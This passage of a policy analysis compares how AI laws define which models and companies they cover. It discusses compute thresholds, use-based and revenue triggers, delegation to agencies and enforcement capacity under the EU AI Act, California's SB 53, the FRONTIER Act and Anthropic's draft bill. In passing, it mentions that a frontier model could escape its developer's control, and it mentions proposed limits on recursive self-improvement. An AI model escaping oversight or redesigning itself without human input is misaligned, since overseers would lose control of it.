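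The Commission could instead designate the model that directs the others, since the designation criteria include a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Triggers based on use avoid the problem. If ten models together rank job applicants, the EU regulates them as one high-risk system. Ball and Ramakrishnan's company trigger would also cover the combination if its developer spent enough on research, but not if a small company assembled it from other developers' models.

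### Applying the rules to Firm D

Suppose Firm D builds its application on Llama 3.1 405B and trains the model further on 20 billion tokens of its own data. The additional compute is:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^9) ≈ 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 0.13 per cent of the original compute, so Firm D is far below the EU's one-third line and does not become the model's provider. It would also be far below the substitute line of 3.3 × 10^24, which would apply if it did not know how much compute Meta had used. If its application had a high-risk use, such as ranking job candidates, Firm D would have duties as the provider of that system.

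The result would change if Firm D were based outside the EU and had built its application on a model whose developer clearly excluded use in the EU. Firm D would then become the provider of the whole model by selling the application in the EU, however little training it had added. If training the original model had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations, Firm D would have the full duties for a systemic-risk model.

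SB 53 does not cover Firm D's version of Llama on either reading, because the total is well below 10^26 operations. The choice of reading would matter if the original had taken 1.2 × 10^26. If Firm D inherited that compute, it would be a frontier developer and would have to publish a transparency report before or when it released a substantially modified version. If only its own 4.9 × 10^22 operations counted, it would have no obligations under SB 53. Under Curl's middle path, the answer would depend on whether selling an application built on a fine-tuned model amounts to a substantial AI development business.

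## How much of the burden should fall on smaller developers and users

Many compliance costs vary little with a company's size, so the same duty takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A duty that cost $5 million a year would take 12.5 per cent of Firm B's $40 million in revenue, but 1 per cent of a company's $500 million. Legislators can exempt small firms, but an exemption based on size would also cover a small firm whose model is dangerous.

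This trade-off became a public dispute in the United States in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

### Who Anthropic's draft would cover

According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model and would have independent evaluators check the laboratories' models. It would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

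Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the draft a "translation" into legislative language of ideas the company had published in June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his statement at length and criticises it. In the June document, the *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommends covering developers that meet both of these conditions:

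- They develop models that take more than 10^25 operations to train.
- They earn more than $500 million a year in AI-derived revenue, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A covered developer would have to publish a safety framework, a report on each significantly more capable model and a general risk report every six months. It would also have to engage an independent evaluator, maintain a security programme and report serious incidents within 15 days. There is no lighter tier, so a developer would have all of these duties or none.

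### David Sacks's objection

Sacks, the venture capitalist and former Trump adviser, attacked the draft the day after it leaked. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive called for federal legislation, Sacks added that 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of what leading models now use. According to EconoTimes, he argued that well-funded laboratories could afford safeguards more easily than smaller firms and independent developers.

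Anthropic replies that it recommends the 10^25 threshold only for large developers and that a threshold of 10^26 misses most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

Sacks's arithmetic is correct if leading models take 10^27 operations to train. But Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some of the most capable models took fewer than 10^26, within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold.

His claim about start-ups is wrong if the draft kept the framework's second condition, as Cimino's description implies. Firm B's model is above 10^25 operations, but the rules wouldn't apply until the firm's revenue had grown more than twelvefold or it spent over $1 billion a year on research. If revenue doubled every year, that growth would take nearly four years, and Firm B would no longer be a small company by then.

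The word "eventually" matters more for established technology companies. Training runs of 10^25 operations keep getting cheaper, so coverage will depend mostly on the financial condition, and the framework does not define "AI-derived revenue". A payments company that earns $600 million a year from products that contain some AI, and trains one customer-service model past 10^25 operations, might have the same duties as Anthropic. Congress could prevent this by counting only revenue from selling access to large models or from products built mainly on them.

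For now, the two conditions cover few companies. Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), an article in a Chinese business publication, counts five: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That is probably slightly low, because it leaves out Nvidia, another large company. Nvidia easily meets the financial condition, and training its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on 9 trillion tokens took about 1.8 × 10^25 operations by the 6 × P × D formula.

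### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Critics of Anthropic's draft usually compare it with the US House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It is pending in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times Anthropic's figure. Developers that pass it fall into one of three tiers, depending on their finances over the previous 36 months.

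| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Published safety framework, annual independent audit, registration, regular reports on risks from internal use |
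| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The spending thresholds cover three years, so an average of about $333 million a year is enough to put a developer in the middle tier. They count spending on any kind of AI development, including fine-tuning and security.

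An earlier version, drafted in June, relied on revenue alone. It covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year and put those above $500 million in a higher class, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. McGuireWoods, in *The Great American AI Act* (2026), expected the draft's mandatory duties to affect relatively few leading developers.

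The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, removed the June draft's revenue floor from the lowest tier and added spending tests to the others. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had no duties as a frontier developer under the June draft, but would have basic duties under the Act. A company with $600 million in revenue and little AI spending would move from the draft's higher class to the Act's lowest tier.

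The FRONTIER Act's text partly supports Anthropic's complaint about a threshold of 10^26 operations. A large developer's safety framework must apply to "each frontier model", and developers must publish transparency reports only for frontier models. Claude models below the threshold would therefore be exempt from both requirements, as they are under SB 53.

Congress could fix this without lowering the threshold for other companies by extending a large developer's duties to all its powerful models. Anthropic's framework takes this approach for six-monthly risk reports, which would cover every model a developer offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier model it uses internally.

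### Ways to spare small firms, and how they fail

A revenue floor is the easiest exemption to apply, and revenue gives a rough idea of what a company can afford. Anthropic gave another reason for exempting smaller companies when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, saying that start-ups and smaller companies "are less likely to develop powerful models". This is true of most start-ups, but a laboratory funded by investors could raise several billion dollars and train one of the world's best models before it has any customers. Somebody could steal that model, or it could escape its developer's control, regardless of the company's revenue.

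A spending floor would cover this laboratory but miss one that reached the frontier cheaply. The FRONTIER Act adds affiliates' spending together to stop companies from dividing it among related firms, but its definition of an affiliate refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition excludes a parent company that owns a research subsidiary directly, so the parent's spending would not count towards the subsidiary's total. A court might reject that reading, and Congress could remove the doubt by adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary".

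It also matters whether a law requires a developer to meet both the revenue and spending floors or only one. Consider a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year, has no revenue and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Anthropic's framework would give it the full set of duties because meeting either floor is enough. The FRONTIER Act requires both, so the laboratory would stay in the lowest tier. If it never released the model, it would not have to publish a transparency report and would mainly have to report critical safety incidents. It is hard to see what the $50 million revenue condition achieves here, since a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford to write a safety framework. If the aim is to protect non-profit institutes, Congress could exempt them explicitly.

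A training-cost floor, such as the $100 million one in California's vetoed SB 1047, exempts anyone who trains only small models, but it covers less as computation becomes cheaper. It also doesn't count spending on the research behind a model. A company might spend $500 million developing a more efficient method, then use it to train an excellent model for $50 million.

Under lighter tiers, no developer is completely exempt. The regulator learns that the small company has a frontier model, and can look more closely if the model seems dangerous. But small developers can still face heavy penalties. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the transparency and reporting rules, whatever the developer's size. Forty days of the maximum fine for one violation would equal Firm B's annual revenue. Courts might rarely impose that much, but investors and insurers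 would have to consider the possibility. Anthropic's framework recommends penalties that scale with global revenue.

A research exemption, such as the one for universities in New York's original RAISE Act, protects work that nobody intends to sell. The FRONTIER Act's definitions include no such exemption, although few universities could afford a training run of 10^26 operations. A research exemption is vulnerable because it depends on who trains a model and why. A university's model can be stolen or published like any other, and a company could pay a university to train a model and then license it. A legislature could limit the problem by ending the exemption when someone sells the model or releases its parameters.

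### Running Firm B through the tests

Suppose Firm B spends $120 million a year on AI development and has annual revenue of $40 million. The table shows its position now, with a model trained using 2 × 10^25 operations, and its position if it trained a larger model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations while its revenue stayed the same.

| Rule | Firm B now | Firm B with the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Full systemic-risk duties unless it rebuts the presumption | The same |
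| SB 1047 (vetoed) | None | None, because the chips would cost about $84 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price |
| June House draft | None | None, because revenue is below $50 million |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Basic tier |
| Anthropic's framework | None | None |

Firm B thus has the heaviest duties in Europe and none under any of the American proposals, although its model is the same. Lowering the American compute threshold to 10^25 would not change this if the law kept Anthropic's financial condition.

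That is a good result if Firm B's model is ordinary. But if it matches the best models, four of the five rules don't cover a system that a regulator would want to examine. The larger model in the right-hand column is probably even more capable, and only the FRONTIER Act and the EU AI Act would cover it.

One solution is to use 10^25 operations only as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler propose. Every developer above that threshold could send the agency a short notice with its compute estimate and any results from dangerous-capability tests, while audits and safety frameworks would still apply only to large companies. The agency would then need the authority to require more of Firm B if its results were worrying.

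### What use-based laws cost

Use-based laws affect many more companies than rules on frontier developers, which apply to only a few. CSIS notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered auditors and companies that supply computing power. Use-based laws extend to the employers, banks and hospitals that buy AI, including small ones in Colorado. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, but it would not reduce the burden of use-based laws. According to its sponsors' summary, states could still regulate deployers and users.

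The best-known official cost estimates accompanied the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The Commission expected a provider to spend about €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having it checked. These costs add up to roughly 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. An organisation using the system would spend about €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight.

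These figures leave out a larger fixed cost. Providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system, a set of internal procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. In a 2021 study for the Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that creating one from nothing costs €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it costs about €71,400 a year. Firm C, the bank, already has similar procedures because of banking regulation and could adapt them. If Firm D had annual revenue of €2 million and sold software that ranks job candidates, creating the system would cost 10 to 16 per cent of that revenue. The final Act reduces this burden by letting providers adapt the system to the size of their organisation.

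These figures are uncertain forecasts, based partly on standard assumptions about how long administrative tasks take and what staff earn. Legislators changed the duties and the list of high-risk uses after 2021. The EU has also postponed most of the high-risk duties, so companies cannot yet report what full compliance costs. Costs also vary widely around the averages. A bank that rejects a thousand loan applications a month needs far more human review than a firm that hires two people a year. The estimates are best read as orders of magnitude: thousands of euros for each system, and possibly hundreds of thousands for a company's first.

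Small costs add up when a law covers many organisations. If 20,000 deployers each spent €6,500 a year on oversight, the total would be €130 million a year, the same as five frontier laboratories spending €26 million each. The disputed American proposals have no equally detailed figure. EconoTimes reports no cost estimate from Sacks, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors give none in their summary.

Exempting small developers can also shift the burden to their customers. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model still has to know when the model is unreliable. If the developer has no duty to document this, the hospital must pay for its own tests, buy from a larger supplier or accept the risk.

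### Do large laboratories favour rules that hurt their rivals?

Huxiu accuses Anthropic's draft of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules or the agency that governs it for its own benefit. It argues that companies already at the frontier could adapt most cheaply, while latecomers would have to pay for safety teams, outside evaluations and reporting systems all at once. Huxiu also points out that Anthropic could advertise its existing safety procedures to government buyers, and that predictable regulation would reassure investors as the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

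Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 gives the charge some support. The company said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A law that requires what a company already does adds little to that company's costs and more to those of less prepared competitors.

The main reply to the charge that the rules are meant to keep small rivals out of the market is that the strictest duties fall on the largest laboratories, including Anthropic. A company with that aim would be unlikely to propose exempting small rivals. A new entrant would have no duties until it earned $500 million a year from AI or spent $1 billion on research, and even a $20 million compliance bill would then be at most 4 per cent of the revenue or 2 per cent of the research budget. The charge is more plausible for a challenger just above either threshold, which would have the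 same duties as a company twenty times its size. Such a company would face lighter duties under the FRONTIER Act's tiers.

Many safety advocates have nearly the opposite complaint. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft protects Anthropic's business by regulating the company too lightly. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome audits". If he is right, latecomers could also buy cheap audits, which would weaken Huxiu's argument that the draft would create an expensive barrier for them.

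The draft could still favour large laboratories by replacing stricter state laws. The companies those laws cover would get most of the savings. Small rivals would be no worse off, but the public might lose some protection. Hashim reports that Cimino has called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz have interests too, since venture capitalists profit when start-ups face fewer rules. The wording of the coverage test is therefore a better guide than motives to who would bear the burden. A threshold of 10^25 operations with Anthropic's financial condition would place no burden on Firm B. Without that condition, the same threshold would put the firm in roughly the position it is already in under EU rules. For start-ups, keeping the financial condition therefore matters more than the number of operations.

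## Who may redraw the line as the technology changes

Any figure in these laws, whether a number of computing operations or a sum of money, will eventually go out of date. If a legislature fixes the figure in a statute, companies can rely on it, but it stays the same until lawmakers find time to amend it. An agency with the power to change the figure can update it sooner, but companies then have less certainty and opponents may challenge each change in court.

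The power to change a numerical limit helps only while the limit is based on the right measure. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), describes how American export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed. Commercial computers soon became that fast, and the Clinton administration had to revise the limit repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

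According to the LawAI paper, an agency can change a rule more easily than Congress can amend a statute and usually knows more about the subject, but a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. Legislators can combine the two approaches by writing a general definition and telling an agency to supply the details. Executive Order 14110 similarly described dangerous abilities in general terms, required the Commerce Department to define and regularly update the "technical conditions" for reporting, and set a threshold of 10^26 operations to apply until the department acted.

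Officials can also misuse the power to redraw the line. An agency could raise a threshold to exempt a politically favoured company, or keep an obsolete threshold because the industry likes it.

### The European Commission's power to amend the threshold

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold of 10^25 operations, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when technological changes such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. The Commission would use a "delegated act", a form of secondary legislation, after consulting experts from the member states. Under Article 97, either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can then block the change by objecting within three months, and either can extend this period to six months.

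The Commission could not use this power to rewrite the whole test. The EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, so basing the test on the company's revenue instead of the model's capabilities would almost certainly require a new law.

The Commission can also move the boundary without changing the threshold, by revising its guidelines on which computation counts. If it stopped counting the computation used to generate private training data, for example, some models would drop below 10^25. Parliament and the Council could not veto such a revision, but the guidelines do not bind the EU's courts.

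The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, managed the technical work on the threshold through a group of 15 outside experts, who produced six studies on general-purpose models between September 2024 and June 2025. In the study on compute, Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the threshold, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. They also warn that science alone cannot easily determine which models the threshold should cover or when to update it, because the answers depend on the aims of the regulation. Their advice to raise the threshold to 10^26, which does not represent the Commission's position, therefore depends on their view that it should identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

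The Commission had not committed to an update when Bertuzzi reported on the question in April 2026, and the Act as consolidated in July still used 10^25. The Commission has some reason to wait, since it gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026 and is still learning from companies' notifications. But while it waits, more models cross the threshold each month, and their providers must prepare for duties that the Commission might later remove.

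### California's annual review

An early version of California's SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar power to update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators removed that power as one of several changes that addressed opponents' concerns, according to another Assembly analysis. The California Department of Technology must instead send the legislature recommended changes to the definition.

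The department must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), and new ones every year. The recommendations concern the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". According to Goodwin (2025), the department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. The definitions should continue to cover developers at the frontier and those with large resources.

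Orrick attributes the review to a concern that more developers could cross a fixed compute threshold as computing improves, which it calls "scope creep". Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 suggests that the department should worry at least as much about capable models that stay below the threshold. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, but its evidence will be weakest on those models because most of the required reports come from companies already inside the perimeter.

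The review is also slow to change the law. Most California statutes take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them. A recommendation made in January 2027 would normally change the law in January 2028 at the earliest, unless two-thirds of each house voted to treat the bill as urgent.

New York and Illinois also wrote their thresholds into their statutes. Agencies can usually clarify a statutory definition but cannot override it. A general power to make rules about audits or incident reports would therefore not let officials in either state lower the threshold to 10^25. They would need express power to change the definition.

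An outdated definition does less harm if the duties attached to it are light. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states' laws, supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That argument will apply less to California if the state adopts stricter duties.

### The Newsom administration's November report

On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom's administration published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". Companies would need independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit "recursive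 self-improvement", in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

California is unlikely to apply the full set of duties to every company that sells AI, even though the announcement refers to "all AI companies". Taken literally, that phrase would remove the compute threshold for the baseline standards, so Firm D, which adapts an open-weight model for its own product, would have to meet them. But the same announcement describes independent oversight of "powerful AI models", and the bills that followed still use thresholds. Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 and SB 27 implement the report's recommendations, and in places go further, but meaningfully restrict only frontier laboratories.

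The proposals would give officials much more discretion than SB 53 does. Under SB 27, the government would decide how the limits on AI development change over time. A legislature could grant this power over what covered companies may do and still keep the definition of a covered company in the statute.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Legislators introduced AB 1 more than three weeks before the Department of Technology's first recommendations were due, so the department's annual review may have little influence on the first major revision of SB 53.

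### What American courts let an agency change

Congress can authorise a federal agency to redraw the perimeter, but three legal doctrines affect how Congress should write the statute. These doctrines apply to federal agencies, while California's courts have their own rules on what the state legislature may delegate.

Under a doctrine called Chevron deference, federal courts used to accept an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, and the agency's view matters only if it persuades them.

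The LawAI paper explains the difference with a dispute over electric motors. A federal law regulated "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy decided that these included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the law ambiguous and the department's interpretation reasonable, so it upheld the rule. Today a court would probably choose whichever interpretation was more faithful to the statute. A company could bring the same kind of case against an agency that interpreted "frontier model" broadly. *Loper Bright* would not prevent an agency from defining the term if Congress had expressly told it to.

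The nondelegation doctrine limits how much lawmaking power Congress may give away. A statute must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, which is an easy standard to meet. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935. When LawAI published its analysis, some commentators expected the Court to make the test stricter, but in June 2025 the Court applied the existing test and upheld a broad delegation in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

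The major questions doctrine is a greater risk for AI rules. Under this doctrine, courts require clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic or political significance. In 2022 the Supreme Court used it to reject a federal rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. Deciding which AI models need a licence could also count as a major question.

The LawAI analysis suggests how different wordings would fare in a federal statute:

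| Wording | What the agency could probably do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A general definition of "frontier model" that does not mention an agency | Propose an interpretation | A court could prefer another one |
| Models that perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 | Apply the standard case by case | A new compute figure each year could face a challenge, because no agency has express power to set it |
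| A compute threshold that a named agency may update | Change the number | The agency could not switch to another measure |
| "Technical conditions" that a named agency must define and update | Change the number and perhaps the measure | A later switch to capability tests could raise a major question |

Congress would be safest if it named the agency, expressly directed it to update the definition, stated the purpose and listed the measures the agency may use, including capability tests. Maldonado's proposal to have the Commerce Department's testing body define frontier models could work if Congress wrote it this way. But no list can include a measure that nobody has thought of, so Congress might still have to amend the law after an unexpected technical change.

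Even a lawful update takes from several months to several years. A federal agency must normally publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them and wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. A White House review of important rules typically adds several months. Congress can set a deadline or let the agency skip some of these steps, but this reduces public scrutiny.

### Definitions that change without an amendment

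A legislature can also write a definition whose reach changes automatically. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also models expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. As algorithms improved, the second test would have covered models trained with less and less compute.

The final version replaced that test with the $100 million cost test. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the required number of operations, but only the legislature could have changed the cost figure. The agency could therefore have done little to cover smaller models, which cost far less than $100 million to train. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 objected that nobody could update the threshold to include other measures.

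Another method comes from American chemical regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies have made in the United States, and any chemical not on the list counts as "new" and needs clearance. An AI law could similarly cover models whose abilities regulators do not yet understand, and stop covering them once they do. The LawAI paper acknowledges that this would be hard to put into practice, since somebody would have to decide when a model was familiar enough to exempt. It would also be a poor way to control dangers that regulators already understand.

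### Why Europe may raise its threshold while California lowers its own

If the EU followed Erben and colleagues' advice and California passed AB 1, the EU's threshold would rise from 10^25 to 10^26 and California's would fall from 10^26 to 10^25. Firm A's newest model and Firm B's model are both between the two figures, so the EU would no longer presume that they pose systemic risk, but California would class them as frontier models.

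Both changes can be reasonable because the threshold works differently in each law. In the EU, a provider of any size takes on the heaviest duties once its model passes the threshold. AB 1 would reserve its heaviest duties for companies that also spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, so a lower compute threshold would not impose them on every company that passed it. The EU can also designate a dangerous model that falls below its threshold. SB 53 gives California no equivalent power, so the state needs a threshold low enough to cover the models that concern it.

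The case for raising the EU's threshold has nevertheless weakened since Erben and colleagues wrote, because of Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 Claude models. At the higher threshold, the Commission could cover most of those models only by designating them individually. It could instead keep the threshold at 10^25 and quickly release outdated models when their providers contest the presumption. That would reduce the burden on companies like Firm B while still covering efficient models at the frontier.

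Someone would also need the authority to revise the spending threshold in a company trigger such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's.

### Letting an industry body define the perimeter

Congress could instead leave the details to a self-regulatory body. In American finance, most brokerage firms that deal with the public must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for its members. A similar body for AI could require developers to join once their models reached a certain score on a capability test. The body's technical staff could revise the required score every few months and change the test when a new training method made it misleading.

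Such a body would still need a legal perimeter. FINRA's depends on Congress's definitions of "broker" and "dealer". Unless a law required AI developers to join, the body would cover only volunteers, as the White House accord of September 2026 does. In any such law, Congress would have to define who must join, and the body could refine that definition only within the limits Congress set.

The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give a private organisation. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a private horse racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission could not properly control the authority's rules. Congress then let the commission change those rules, and in 2024 the same court accepted that solution. A private AI body would probably need similar supervision. Supervision need not make the body slow, since the Securities and Exchange Commission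 normally has 45 days to decide on a rule that FINRA proposes, and about eight months at most.

California already gives private bodies a smaller role. SB 813, which Newsom signed in 2026, creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems. Assessing a company's models would not give them authority to decide which companies the law covers.

Conflicts of interest would be more serious in AI than in finance. FINRA has thousands of members, while Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier. Each company would know how a proposed membership rule affected its rivals. They could agree on a definition that left out their own most efficient models, or one that imposed large costs on a new competitor. A government agency with the power to reject or rewrite the rules could reduce this risk, but it would need nearly as much technical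 knowledge as an agency that wrote the definition itself.

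## How the choice of scope affects enforcement

Whatever the scope, an agency has to identify the companies covered, prove that a company is covered if it disputes this, and supervise all of them with the staff available. What each step requires of the agency varies greatly among the four kinds of trigger.

### Finding the covered companies

Most AI laws start with self-classification, meaning that each company decides whether the law covers it. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, takes this approach. An employer that screens candidates with an automated tool must publish an independent bias audit, but only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. It could not determine how many of the other 373 were breaking the law, because an employer might use no such tool or might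 have decided that its tool did not count.

According to a December 2025 audit by New York's state comptroller, the responsible city department received two complaints in about two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Complaints are a weak source of information under a use trigger because job applicants seldom know that software ranked them.

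A compute trigger also depends on self-classification, because in the EU the provider notifies the Commission. But few companies can afford such large training runs, and some of their duties require them to publish documents. In August 2026, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. Anyone can notice that a public document is missing, so a failure to publish is easier to detect than a failure to keep internal records.

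*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowing and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. Whistleblowers are most useful for checking compute, because employees may be the only people outside management who know the true total. Cloud companies also hold useful records, but the EU may lack the authority to demand them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November 2026 letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups and researchers. The letter argues that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

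A regulator could check a revenue threshold against figures that companies already report, but a threshold for spending on "frontier AI research" would require access to a company's internal records, because no accounting standard requires a separate figure for that spending.

### Registration

Under a registration system, a developer must identify itself to the government before it can sell its products. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that American agencies already register cars, pesticides and medical devices, but the United States has no registry for AI models. China has one for algorithms and chatbots. Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly first proposed a registry for large models in 2023, with a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose that threshold because governments did not know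 what developers were building beyond it. They did not claim that models became dangerous at that level.

To register a model, a developer would confidentially tell the government the model's size, training compute and data sources, what tests the developer had run, and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The developer would not have to pass any test. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they used a model without checking its registration, much as American employers must check that a new employee may legally work. This would give developers a commercial reason to register and spread the checking across thousands of customers. It would also reach foreign developers that have no office in the country. If the government discovered a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model.

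Buyers would need a way to tell whether an unregistered model was illegal or too small to need registration. Firm D, which builds on an open-weight model, could not work this out if the original developer kept the model's training compute secret. The registry could solve this by also listing models it had confirmed as exempt, but this would mean more paperwork for small developers. Buyer checks also do not cover a model that has no buyers, such as one that Firm A keeps for its own research. Hadfield leaves open whether the checks should apply when a business uses a downloaded model only internally.

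### What the agency must prove

| Trigger | Main sources of information | What is in dispute if a company denies it is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers' notices, whistleblowers, possibly cloud records | The number of operations and which ones count |
| Use | Complaints, registers of high-risk systems, existing sector regulators | What the system did in particular decisions |
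| Company | Accounts, tax filings, ownership records | Which revenue or spending counts, and who controls which company |
| Capability or designation | Test results, expert alerts | Whether the model meets the standard, and whether the agency followed its own criteria |

The difficulty also depends on who has the burden of proof. The EU's presumption puts it on the provider, but California has no equivalent. In a lawsuit under SB 53, the Attorney General would normally have to show that a company had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or had started training one and intended to exceed that figure. If the company calculated 9 × 10^25 and the state's expert calculated 1.1 × 10^26, the case could depend on chip logs that only the company holds.

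Under a use trigger, the agency may have to prove separately for many decisions that a system materially influenced the outcome. Showing that a bank's software materially influenced one loan refusal does not show that it influenced the next, especially if loan officers use it differently. This is the practical reason for the presumption in Colorado's draft rules.

An agency also needs the power to question a company before anyone has determined whether that company is covered. If the agency's investigative powers apply only to covered companies, a company can refuse to hand over the figures that would show it is covered. A legislature can avoid this by letting the agency demand a narrow set of facts, such as training compute and annual revenue, from any company it reasonably suspects of being near the coverage threshold.

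### Staff and workload

Estimates of the AI Office's size differ. Its safety unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in a parliamentary reply that the unit had over 40 staff and the whole office more than 140, as quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The European Commission has elsewhere put the total at more than 125. The Commission is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026). Much of the office does other work, such as promoting AI innovation.

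The EU's AI Office grew more slowly than the Commission planned. It was due to have more than 140 staff when it opened in June 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Some months later, Voss, a member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff, with only about 30 of them working on the AI Act, and called for more than 200. More recently, eight think tanks asked the Commission to expand the enforcement team to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

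Banking gives some idea of how many people close supervision takes. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, or 120 to 160 people in all. If the AI Office's 36 safety staff supervised only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, each company would get about seven. If 20 providers had systemic-risk models, each would get fewer than two. The comparison is rough. Banks have far more branches, products and subsidiaries than AI laboratories, but AI supervisors are still developing the kind of risk measures that bank examiners already have.

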